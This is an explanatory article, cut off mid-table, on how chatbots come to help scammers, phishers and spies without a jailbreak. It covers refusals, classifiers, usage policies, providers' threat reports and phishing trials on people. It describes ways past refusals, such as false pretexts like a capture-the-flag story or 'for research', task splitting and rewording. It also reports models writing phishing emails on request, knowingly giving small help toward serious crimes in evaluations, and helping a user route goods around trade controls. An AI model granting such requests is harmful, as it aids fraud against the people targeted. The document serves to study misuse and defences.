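# Malicious uses of chatbots that never required a jailbreak

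## What a jailbreak is, and the other ways a chatbot comes to help with harm

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer typed requests with text or computer code. The answers come from a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing how to continue a text. The companies that run these models train them to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it was trained to refuse. A scammer who needs an affectionate message in English can get one without a jailbreak by asking for a translation.

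The trickster and the scammer may both go on to hurt somebody, but only the trickster had to get past a safeguard. Scammers appear often in the companies' own records. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that fraud networks probably working from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for translation, scripts and dealing with victims. People often confuse refusals, breaches of the rules and jailbreaks, and whether a count of jailbreaks can cover this kind of misuse depends on how one defines each of them.

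### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A refusal is a model's declining to do what a user asks. Refusals come mainly from training. After the first stage, a model will continue almost any text a user supplies, harmful or not. Developers then train it further on examples of good and bad responses, and the good ones include polite refusals of requests for, say, a working virus. The model learns a general tendency from these examples, not a list of forbidden sentences, and applies it to new requests. It does this unevenly in borderline cases, and jailbreaks exploit the fact that it may respond differently when the same request is reworded.

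Large providers add classifiers, separate programs that score requests or answers for signs of abuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes classifiers that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, so that the system can end a harmful exchange. NIST also warns that attackers can fool classifiers, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. Joyce (2025), Google's vice-president for threat intelligence, reported in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that the company strengthened both its classifiers and the model itself after finding hackers using Gemini.

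The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this layering of safeguards defence-in-depth. It also reports that sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure measures how often safeguards fail under attack, so it does not cover a scammer whose translation request meets no refusal.

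Training and classifiers work on what passes through the chatbot. They cannot control what the user later does with an answer, so the provider has to rely on rules for that.

### Refusals and the usage policy

A usage policy is the provider's set of rules on what customers may do with the model and its outputs. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds anyone who submits a request, prohibits generating content for scams or phishing (messages that pose as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money) and running fake review operations. It lists jailbreaking as a separate offence, under abuse of the platform. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, also separate the two, prohibiting "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" in one list and circumventing OpenAI's safeguards in another. OpenAI also prohibits using ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out multi-step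 tasks, for phishing or false testimonials.

OpenAI prohibits the "use of output from our tools for fraud or scams", according to a company statement in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has been actively banning users if they’re suspected of malicious activities*. Because the rule concerns how output is used, a translated message can be harmless in the chat window but break the rules once it reaches a victim, even if its wording hasn't changed.

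Safeguards can therefore block users who have broken no rules and let through others who have. A security researcher with permission to test a company's network may be blocked, for example. Anthropic states that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and lets such users apply for adjusted safeguards. The scammer with the translation broke the rules but was not blocked. What the scammer received is a permitted output, meaning an answer that the model gives to a request as asked, whether or not the provider's rules allow how it is used. "Permitted" means that the safeguards let the answer through.

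A user who breaks the rules can lose their account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators learn of suspicious activity from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, work out what the person was doing, ban the accounts, and share what they learned with the people who maintain the classifiers and policies. Some of these investigations are published in a threat report, which describes the abuse a provider found and the accounts it banned.

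Most of what the public knows about chatbot misuse comes from such documents, and their headline numbers are counts of policy violations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports over 40 networks since February 2024 that violated its usage policies. Anthropic studied 832 accounts linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which it had banned for violating its usage policies. Neither figure is a count of jailbreaks, and deriving one would require knowing how the chatbot came to help in each case.

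### Four routes to harmful help

The help can come about in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| What happens | Example | Is it a jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless-looking request gets an answer | A romance scammer asks for a good-night message in Polish and receives it | No |
| An openly harmful request gets an answer | A user asks for a fake charity appeal, admits that he will keep the money, and receives it | No |
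| A refusal gives way to rewording or a false pretext | A user whom the chatbot will not help into a stranger's email account claims to own it, and receives help | Disputed |
| A prompt built for the purpose defeats the refusal | A user pastes in a prompt designed to switch refusals off and receives what the chatbot had withheld | Yes |

Harmless-looking requests include a lot of routine work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes an influence operation (an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) that used a chatbot for its internal reporting. A model has little reason to refuse to write an office report.

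Granting an openly harmful request is a different sort of failure, because the safeguard does not act even though the purpose is plain. Anthropic has found this in its own tests. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in certain settings where they operated a computer, and in some instances knowingly gave small amounts of help towards serious crimes, including some involving chemical weapons. These were evaluations, not actual crimes, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, the finding shows that a model can give harmful help without being tricked, which is a clear safeguard failure that a count of jailbreaks would miss.

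People disagree about whether lying to a chatbot to get past a refusal counts as a jailbreak. In a clear example from Joyce, someone asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system that an intruder had already broken into, and Gemini answered that a detailed response would not be safe. The person then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which students and professionals attack practice systems, and Gemini gave useful information. The person used the same story for several weeks to get help with phishing and other attacks.

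Joyce classifies this as bypassing safeguards, and there is a good argument for doing so, since the model had refused until the user deceived it. But the deception was a sentence that honest contestants type every day. It required no special prompt, only a willingness to lie, and a model that cannot check who is typing has little basis for telling a liar from an honest contestant. Rewording is even more ambiguous, since honest users also rephrase a request after a mistaken refusal. The dispute over labels has reached security blogs, where flyingpenguin's *Mark of the Prompt* accuses Google's threat analysts of relying on a "jailbreak frame" because the alternative is uncomfortable for them.

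There is no such dispute about prompts built to defeat a refusal. According to Computer Weekly, Google's January 2025 report mentioned only a "handful" of cases in which hackers tried publicly known jailbreak prompts on Gemini, and with little effort. A small number of jailbreaks can still pose a large danger. Google Cloud later described underground services, including one called Xanthorox, whose sellers advertise an independent criminal model but rely partly on jailbroken commercial ones. One jailbreak behind such a service can supply any number of paying customers, yet it would be counted only once.

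In all four routes, a provider stands between the user and the model. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anybody with suitable hardware can then run the model themselves. They can also train away its refusals, after which they don't need a jailbreak. The download does not include the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no account to ban and no log from which to write a threat report, so providers' records do not cover this route. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that these open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the report's 2026 edition adds that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace.

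### Two definitions of a jailbreak

In the narrow sense, a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it otherwise refuses. People who measure safeguards tend to use the word this way. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, wants repeatable jailbreak tests, and its method deals with "carefully crafted prompts" that a user sends in a single turn through the public interface. A tester can send the plain request, record the refusal, then send the crafted version and compare the two responses.

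NIST's glossary is similar. It defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as refusals, and uses a separate term, fine-tuning circumvention, for training the refusals away. The definition limits jailbreaks to prompting but is less strict about what kind of trick counts, so a lie typed into the chat window to get past a refusal could arguably qualify.

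In the broad sense, a jailbreak is any deception that gets a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. This includes lying about one's purpose and task splitting, which means dividing a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Definitions this broad suit people who defend systems and care more about the result than about how the prompt was written. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers changes to the model's weights as well as deceptions such as false roles. NIST treats weight changes separately.

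The choice between a narrow and a broad definition affects any later count of jailbreaks. Suppose a provider publishes ten cases of misuse. In six, the model did work that looked harmless, and in one it granted an openly harmful request. In two, users overcame a refusal with a false story, and in the last, with a crafted prompt. Under the narrow definition, one of the ten cases is a jailbreak, and under the broad one, three are. Suppose investigators then conclude that two of the six harmless-looking cases were task splitting by people who knew the model would refuse the whole project. The broad count rises to five, while the narrow count stays at one. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a real case that counts as a jailbreak under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

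Task splitting also makes the count depend on motive. Ordinary programmers ask for one function at a time because that is how people write programs. A criminal who does the same may be dodging a refusal or just programming, and the log can look identical in both cases. The narrow definition avoids this problem but leaves out people who lied to get the same help.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a jailbreak. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that definitions and evaluation criteria "vary widely", which hinders fair comparison. A percentage of misuse that "involved a jailbreak" therefore means little unless it comes with the definition used.

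### The claim to be tested

The claim is that most documented abuse of chatbots used tasks that each look benign on their own, so counting jailbreaks gives a misleading picture of misuse. The first part can be checked against cases. The conclusion about counting jailbreaks could be wrong even if the first part is true, for instance if the few jailbreaks did most of the damage.

The main support for this claim is OpenAI's summary of the cyber cases in its October 2025 report. According to the summary, the models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", and the banned users generally made otherwise innocuous requests, of the kind that OpenAI places in a "gray zone", and probably put the answers to malicious use elsewhere. OpenAI cannot see what happens outside its platform, so it can only infer this last step. The summary is also a company's account of its own product, and it covers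 only the users OpenAI caught. But OpenAI did describe misuse that the refusals did not prevent, which it could have left out to make its safeguards look better.

Anthropic's more recent *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel the company found, so published cases may not be representative. It adds that sophisticated actors continually test Anthropic's safeguards, which suggests that harmless-looking requests don't meet all their needs. In most of the cyber operations it describes, people had moved from asking questions to using agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools and running code. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the same shift. One instruction to an agent can start a long series of actions,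 so it is no longer clear whether "one at a time" refers to the instruction, which may state a harmful goal outright, or to the steps, each of which may still look like routine computer work.

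## Why a harmful purpose often does not show in the request

A plumber might ask a chatbot to translate a payment reminder into German. The reminder is for an invoice that is two weeks late, and it includes bank details and a Friday deadline. A fraudster who has never done any work for the recipient could ask for a translation of the same text. The requests and the translations may match word for word, even though the plumber is collecting a real debt and the fraudster is attempting theft.

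The harm depends on who is asking, who will receive the message and what the sender will combine it with, such as a list of stolen customer records. None of this is in the text the model receives. Even a model trained perfectly against fraud would translate both a scammer's letter and an identical one from an honest business, because it would have no grounds for treating them differently.

### The argument from missing context

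*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) generalizes this observation, arguing that whether an output does harm depends on the setting in which somebody uses it. A person with bad intentions can use a model without revealing that setting. The model therefore lacks the information it needs to decide correctly, and further training cannot supply it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email that urges a colleague to open a document before a deadline is an ordinary office email. The malicious part is the attachment or the web page behind the link, and the attacker never has to show either to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same point about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading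 context afterwards. They also apply it to cheating students, since a model lacks the information to determine whether an essay question is homework.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks as a separate problem, which developers may be able to fix. But when a model writes a persuasive email for a customer who turns out to be a phisher, no safeguard has malfunctioned. They expect developers who try to solve this inside the model to miss some harmful uses and refuse some innocent ones. They would put most of the defences where the attacks arrive, for example in the email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses that have protected inboxes for decades.

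The claim about emails is too strong. Some people tell the model that they want to deceive somebody, and a model can refuse them without refusing everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow a few exceptions, chiefly material that is harmful whoever holds it, such as sexual images of children. In response, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they do not consider training models to refuse useless. The remaining dispute is over how much misuse can be recognized from the request, which only evidence about actual misuse can settle.

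### A thousand people with the same message

A model that cannot tell an honest user from a fraudster has to give both the same answer, so it makes sense to choose the answer that is best for everybody who might be asking. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company published in January and uses in training, recommends this approach. It accepts that Claude usually cannot verify what people say about themselves, and asks the model to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Each answer then works more like a policy than an individual choice.

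Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or want to avoid an accident, the information is easy to find, and the few who mean harm gain little from it. Claude should therefore probably explain what not to mix and why. Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant about a request for detailed instructions for making such gases at home, because such a request is more plainly for something harmful.

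Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for a translation of the payment reminder and 2 of them are fraudsters. The base rate, which is the share of people making a given request who intend harm, is then 0.2%. If the model refuses everybody, it turns away 998 honest people to stop 2 fraudsters.

A classifier that catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags only 5% of honest users will still flag mostly honest people when fraud is rare. Among 1,000 users, 2 of them fraudsters, it flags an average of 1.8 fraudsters and 49.9 honest users, so only about 3.5% of the people it flags are fraudsters. The classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudster as an honest user, but there are 499 honest users for every fraudster. The table shows how the same classifier performs on requests where fraud is more common.

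| Fraudsters among 1,000 senders | Fraudsters flagged | Honest users flagged | Share of flagged users who are fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

A classifier can therefore be useful for a request that mostly criminals make and nearly useless for one that nearly everybody makes. For half of its flags in the first row to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag only about one honest user in 550 while still catching 90% of fraudsters.

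Even the original figures are optimistic. If the fraudster's text is identical to the plumber's, a classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score. It would flag 5% of fraudsters and 5% of honest users, so a flag would not help distinguish the two groups. Better detection requires evidence from outside the message, which is why providers combine several signals about an account.

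The base rate does not settle the matter, since the severity of the harm counts too. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others, and considers other tasks acceptable even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large. The reasoning can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the base rate, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user, and H the harm that follows from answering a dishonest one. Answering does more good than harm when

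(1 − p) × B > p × H.

With 2 fraudsters in 1,000, that holds as long as H is less than 499 times B. If the translation is worth £2 to an honest user, the break-even point is a loss of £998 per fraudster, and a successful invoice fraud can easily take more.

The case for answering has to rest on how little harm a refusal would prevent, which Anthropic lists among its considerations as the counterfactual impact of the model's help. A fraudster who is refused can paste the reminder into another translation program and continue a minute later. H should include only the harm that the refusal would have stopped, which is close to nothing for a short translation. For a fraudster who needs hundreds of fluent replies a day, the alternatives may be slower or more expensive, which would make H larger.

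Narayanan and Kapoor faced the same trade-off when they corrected their essay. They had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their argument. A reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented, so the only reliable safeguard is to refuse all intimate images. They agreed, and added that many developers do this and that it is worthwhile. As with emails, the model lacks the necessary context, but a blanket refusal restricts honest users much less.

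### The "gray zone" in providers' records

OpenAI described the same difficulty in real cases in its October 2025 report. It used the term "gray zone" for prompts and outputs that could point to either innocent activity or abuse, depending on their context, such as translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI put a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it saw in this zone but gave no percentage.

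One group in that report used ChatGPT in Korean, and its activity overlapped with a hacking campaign that a security company had linked to attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. OpenAI judged many of the group's requests to be dual-use, meaning equally useful for honest and harmful purposes. These requests covered topics such as debugging, cryptography and browser development. Each account also seemed to keep to one narrow job, such as converting browser extensions, so even its full history could look like one developer's ordinary work. But the group also drafted phishing emails and worked on scripts for extracting saved passwords, which are harder to mistake for routine development.

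In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes in three languages, write tender documents and merge spreadsheets. The goods sought included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic concluded that the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers. It said such activity is particularly hard to identify and prevent because each request seems "individually mundane".

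That description fits the quote requests and supplier searches, but not the whole case. The manager also had Claude work out how to route goods to obscure their destination, and used it to write briefings that openly presented the arrangement to the director as a way around European trade controls. The purpose was plain from the content of those briefings. Anthropic reports no refusal and does not explain why Claude helped with them. Missing context therefore cannot excuse this part of the case, which belongs with openly harmful requests that a model grants.

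In a note on dual-use biology in the same report, Anthropic argues that a harmful purpose may be undetectable in principle. It regards open malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, since capable actors can keep to questions with a plausible scientific use. The people asking may not know the purpose themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even perfect knowledge of their intentions would have revealed nothing wrong.

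In two of Anthropic's biology cases, users studied venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims, using techniques that could produce medicines or poisons. Anthropic built its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so the classifier let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, so it is uncertain whether these cases were misuse, although both users broke its rules by connecting from unsupported regions. The company concludes that a classifier alone cannot both enable the benefits and prevent the harm in such fields, and that only vetted users should have access to the most advanced biological capabilities.

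Vetting users is reasonable for virology, where there are few of them and the possible harm is enormous. But a provider probably could not check the credentials of everyone who wants a letter translated.

### How much an innocent framing gains

Chatbots answered the harmless-looking requests in these cases, but the cases do not show how much difference the appearance made. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) measured this experimentally. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models, published the study in February. With advice from police and policy experts, they built conversations around romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as an executive to make an employee send money or information. They created three variants of each crime, for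 a criminal without technical skills, a criminal with them and an organised group.

Every conversation followed a crime through six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, with two fixed prompts at each stage. The researchers wrote two versions of each conversation, one in which the user stated the criminal aim and one in which the user gave an innocent reason for wanting the same information, such as research for a security presentation. They tested the prompts on 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, including two "uncensored" versions that other developers had retrained to remove refusals. They also tried system-level jailbreaks, which are adversarial instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Some of the jailbreaks were publicly available and others came from the institute. The study covered 20,088 evaluations.

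Another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, graded the responses on two six-point scales. The first, actionability, measured how ready the material was for use in a crime. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2, a draft that still needed work 3 and ready-to-use material 4. Scores of 5 and 6 were for tools that could carry out tasks. The second scale, information access, compared the response with what a person could find on the web. A score of 2 meant no more than basic search results, and 4 meant detailed guidance that included troubleshooting. This comparison relied on experts' judgement, since the researchers did not have people search the web.

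The innocent framing raised the average predicted score by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 points for information access. Every model became more helpful, by differing amounts. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 1.25 to 2.03 on actionability, roughly from a refusal to generic information. It became much more willing to answer but gave only slightly more practical help. Across the whole study, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and only 5.6% scored 4 or more, though 22.5% of the uncensored models' responses did.

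The system-level jailbreaks had a negligible effect, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Mai and colleagues warn against reading this result as proof that models are robust, because they tested only low-effort jailbreaks and expect more sophisticated ones to work better. For the same reason, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a plausible pretext works better than a strong jailbreak.

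Many of the prompts counted as "innocent framing" gave a false reason for asking, and the researchers designed them to get around refusals, so the successful ones were jailbreaks in the broad sense. The plumber's impostor needed no pretext. The gain of 0.86 points comes from hiding the purpose, because both versions of each conversation were divided into the same stages. Mai and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an effect of decomposition. In laboratory tests reported in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that people can get help with harmful tasks by splitting them into requests that each look harmless.

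The differences between crimes support the argument from missing context. Identity theft had the most technical prompts and the widest gap, with an actionability score of 1.17 when the user stated the aim and 1.89 when the user hid it. The gap was smaller for romance scams and CEO fraud, and the models gave slightly more help with these even when the user was open about the crime. Mai and colleagues suggest that the boundary between honest and dishonest requests is less clear for social messages. An affectionate message or an urgent note from the boss looks much the same whether the request is honest or not.

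The study measured whether a model supplies crime-specific material or knowledge beyond a web search, so models with low scores could still have been useful to fraudsters. A scammer who already knows the trade may just want fifty polite replies in good English, and a scale that measures information can miss most of the value of that labour.

### When a model can infer the purpose

Even so, a capable model can often infer intentions from incomplete evidence, as people do, most easily when users state their purpose. In its constitution, Anthropic says Claude should explain how to whittle a knife but should refuse if the user asks how to do it in order to kill a sister. Claude may then stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to be joking. In the fraud study, the models also gave less help when the user admitted the crime.

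The context of a request can also help reveal its purpose. A business that builds a product on Claude can tell the model how it is being used, and Anthropic expects Claude to answer a question about medication more readily if the business says it serves hospital teams than if it warns of vulnerable users. In a long conversation, earlier requests help clarify the purpose of later ones. Mai and colleagues describe a model that refused a question about gathering intelligence discreetly because, according to its written reasoning, the "progression strongly indicates malicious intent". In another run, the same model received the same prompt with the same evidence of intent, but it supplied technical details and noted that they could serve good or bad ends.

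Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of inconsistency on a larger scale in *OpenSafeIntent*. They tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. On average, a model answered all five wordings of an ambiguous request safely in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, it answered some wordings safely and others unsafely. AI models generated the prompts and graded the answers, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But a rewording that keeps the meaning provides no new evidence about the user, so it should not affect whether a model that judges intentions well gives a safe answer.

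Failure to recognise the risk explains only some of the unsafe answers. Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the ambiguous prompts that had produced unsafe answers again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though they had just given an unrestricted answer. Being better at recognising risk would not have helped in those cases, because the models could already identify the risk but did not act on it.

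In other cases, even a highly skilled model could not detect the harmful purpose, because the evidence is outside the request. A user can lie, and Anthropic's position is that Claude behaves reasonably if it acts on a sensible interpretation that later proves false, and that the liar bears part of the responsibility. A user can also spread the evidence out. Anthropic's September report describes weapons developers who divided their work between sessions so that no single session revealed the full aim. It also describes a network of dating apps whose instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play. A model with a longer memory could connect the sessions of one account, but not work divided between several accounts or several companies' models.

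Developers can partly avoid the problem by judging the safety of the answer instead of the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse makes it brittle when a user's intent is obscure. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety rules. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the method, a user asks for exact electrical specifications for igniting fireworks. An older model, o3, treated the request as benign and supplied the figures. GPT-5 withheld them, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier.

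Leaving out dangerous details works when an answer contains them, but even then vagueness is not enough. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to the original risky question were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% for answers that turned the question into a safer task and addressed it concretely. The payment reminder has no dangerous details to remove, and a vaguer translation would only be less useful to the plumber.

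## Phishing messages

Phishers pose as someone the recipient trusts. Most phishing messages go out in bulk with identical text, but in spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to one person or a small group. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches.

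Tailoring a phishing message to its recipient used to take a skilled person's time, but chatbots make it quick and easy. This helps a criminal more if writing is a large part of the attack and if people fall for what the chatbot writes.

### What a phisher needs besides text

| Step | What a chatbot's text can supply | What the phisher still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | A summary of what is publicly known about a person | Working addresses and a way to search the web |
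| Drafting | The email and its subject line | A goal, and the judgement to pick a believable pretext |
| Adapting tone and language | Translation, regional vocabulary, a more formal manner | Enough knowledge to notice mistakes |
| Sending | General advice | Accounts or web domains to send from, and delivery past the spam filter |
| Collecting passwords or money | Wording for a fake page, replies to victims | A working website or malicious program, and somewhere to receive the money |

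An agent can do more of the work of phishing than a chatbot that only writes. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o researched each target on the web and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. The resulting profiles of targets were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and the models never refused to do the research. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the researchers about 23 minutes per person for the research and 10 for the email. The tool did both for about four cents. Most of the time saved was therefore research time, which a chatbot without web access would not have saved.

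### Ordinary emails and open deceptions

A good phishing email may contain nothing false except its sender and its link. For the same study, a human expert wrote an invitation that any university laboratory could send. It invited students to join interdisciplinary research projects and included a deadline and a link to a list of openings. Most models refused when the researchers asked for a "phishing email" but wrote the message when the request called it an email. Heiding and colleagues conclude, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that only the sender's intentions separate a high-quality phishing email from a legitimate one. A phisher who asks for an email from the start has no refusal to get around, though some people would call it a jailbreak when the researchers reworded a refused request.

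This argument applies to the invitation but not to all phishing. In tests for Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, ChatGPT wrote a "Final Notice" from the US tax authority about an invented debt, and xAI's chatbot Grok wrote an email telling older people to reply with their bank details and Social Security number. No honest sender needs the Grok email, and few people outside the tax authority need the notice. The Korean-language group in OpenAI's October 2025 report also drafted emails that imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies. A model can recognise much of this phishing from the request itself.

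Even an openly deceptive message can have an honest use, because companies train their staff with examples. Czybik and colleagues told GPT-4o that they needed an email for a university's phishing awareness training, and it supplied three at the first attempt. The stated purpose was true, but a criminal could have typed the same request.

Recipients have evidence that the model writing the email lacks, such as the sender's address. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, people who were suspicious of an email most often pointed to the sender. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also often pointed to the sender when the researchers used it as a detector and showed it the address. It flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, but with so few legitimate emails, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as one in six.

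### The "Phish and Scripts" case

OpenAI's report describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it calls "Phish and Scripts", whose Chinese-speaking operators drafted phishing emails and worked on malicious software. Their activity overlapped with that of hacking groups already known to the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity. The email address used to register at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The operators targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and organisations associated with ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI considered this consistent with work for Chinese intelligence.

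The operators would have the chatbot write a short, formally polite email from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organiser, in English, Japanese, or simplified or traditional Chinese. They then asked for small edits, such as a different tone, regional terms or a reference to a particular institution. Regional terms matter because a reader in Taiwan, for example, may notice vocabulary from the mainland. Yet the operators left implausible sample contact details in the signature blocks, apparently placeholders from the chatbot that they were meant to replace.

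OpenAI concluded that the group gained speed and fluency, with emails ready to send, fewer language errors and quicker adjustments when something failed, but it found no new offensive capability. The operators also looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to compile target lists and matching emails automatically, but OpenAI could not confirm that they did so. OpenAI does not mention that any email requests were refused or that the operators used a pretext, so the drafts appear to have been allowed.

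The finding of no new capability is plausible, since these groups were already sending phishing emails, but it does not cover how many people the emails deceive. A group that could already write clumsy Japanese may deceive more people with good Japanese. OpenAI does not report how many emails the group sent or whether anybody fell for them.

### Trials on people

Heiding had tested GPT-4's emails in an earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), with 112 participants. Between 30% and 44% clicked a link in GPT-4's emails, compared with 19% to 28% for ordinary phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using research on persuasion.

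The later trial, which used the automated tool, seemed to show that models had caught up. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and divided them at random into four groups. The click rate was 12% for a reworked spam email, 54% for the human expert's invitation, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates.

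The apparent tie between the expert and the tool is weak evidence that they are equally effective. With about 25 people in a group, a click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The expert also sent the same email to the whole group, while the tool researched each recipient. A formatting error changed the links in 11 of the expert's 24 emails, and those 11 had a 72% click rate, compared with about 38% for the other 13. The trial does show that tailored emails get far more clicks than a generic one, whether a person or a tool writes them.

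Reuters tested how readily six chatbots would help write phishing emails, and how well the emails worked on older people. Grok wrote a fake charity appeal as soon as a reporter asked for a phishing email aimed at the elderly. Google's Gemini also complied with a direct request, adding that its email was for educational purposes. The others mostly refused when the intent to defraud was plain, but all of them complied after coaxing or a simple pretext, such as a claim that the message was for a novelist or a researcher. With ChatGPT, "please help" was enough. When asked for the fake tax and bank messages, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek refused at first, then complied when told that the request was for research.

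The refusals were also erratic. Grok declined to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one minutes later in a new chat. Claude and Gemini consistently refused to write a similar email for a novel. ChatGPT and Meta AI refused at first but later wrote it. Google said it had retrained Gemini after hearing from Reuters.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) ran a more systematic test alongside this one, trying 40 prompts on each of six models. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, and every other model complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more categories. But Heiding and Lermen counted a model as "jailbroken" whenever it produced phishing text, even in response to a direct request with no trick. Meta AI, for example, wrote an offer of free coffee for a user who had said the aim was to scam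 people. That is a failed safeguard but not a jailbreak in either sense, so the study's title is misleading about what some of its results measure.

For the trial, the reporters picked the nine most promising emails from several dozen, and Heiding sent them to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked. Reuters compares this with a figure from Proofpoint, whose clients' staff fell for 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails they received in 2024. But Proofpoint's figure is per email, and each volunteer received up to three. Counted the same way, the trial's rate is 12 clicks from 268 emails, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's. Office workers and retired volunteers are also hardly comparable, and the trial had no group that received human-written emails. It shows that chatbots' emails can fool some older people, but it doesn't show that they do so better than emails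 written by a person.

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial on 7,741 staff at a German university. For some of them, models running on the team's own computers searched for information about each person, chose a suitable invented sender and wrote the email. The instructions asked for an appealing, professional email without mentioning phishing. The researchers report no refusals. A senior researcher also wrote 100 tailored emails from the same kind of information, which took seven minutes each. Everybody else received a generic email, either a survey invitation written by GPT-4o or a password reminder written by a person.

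| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
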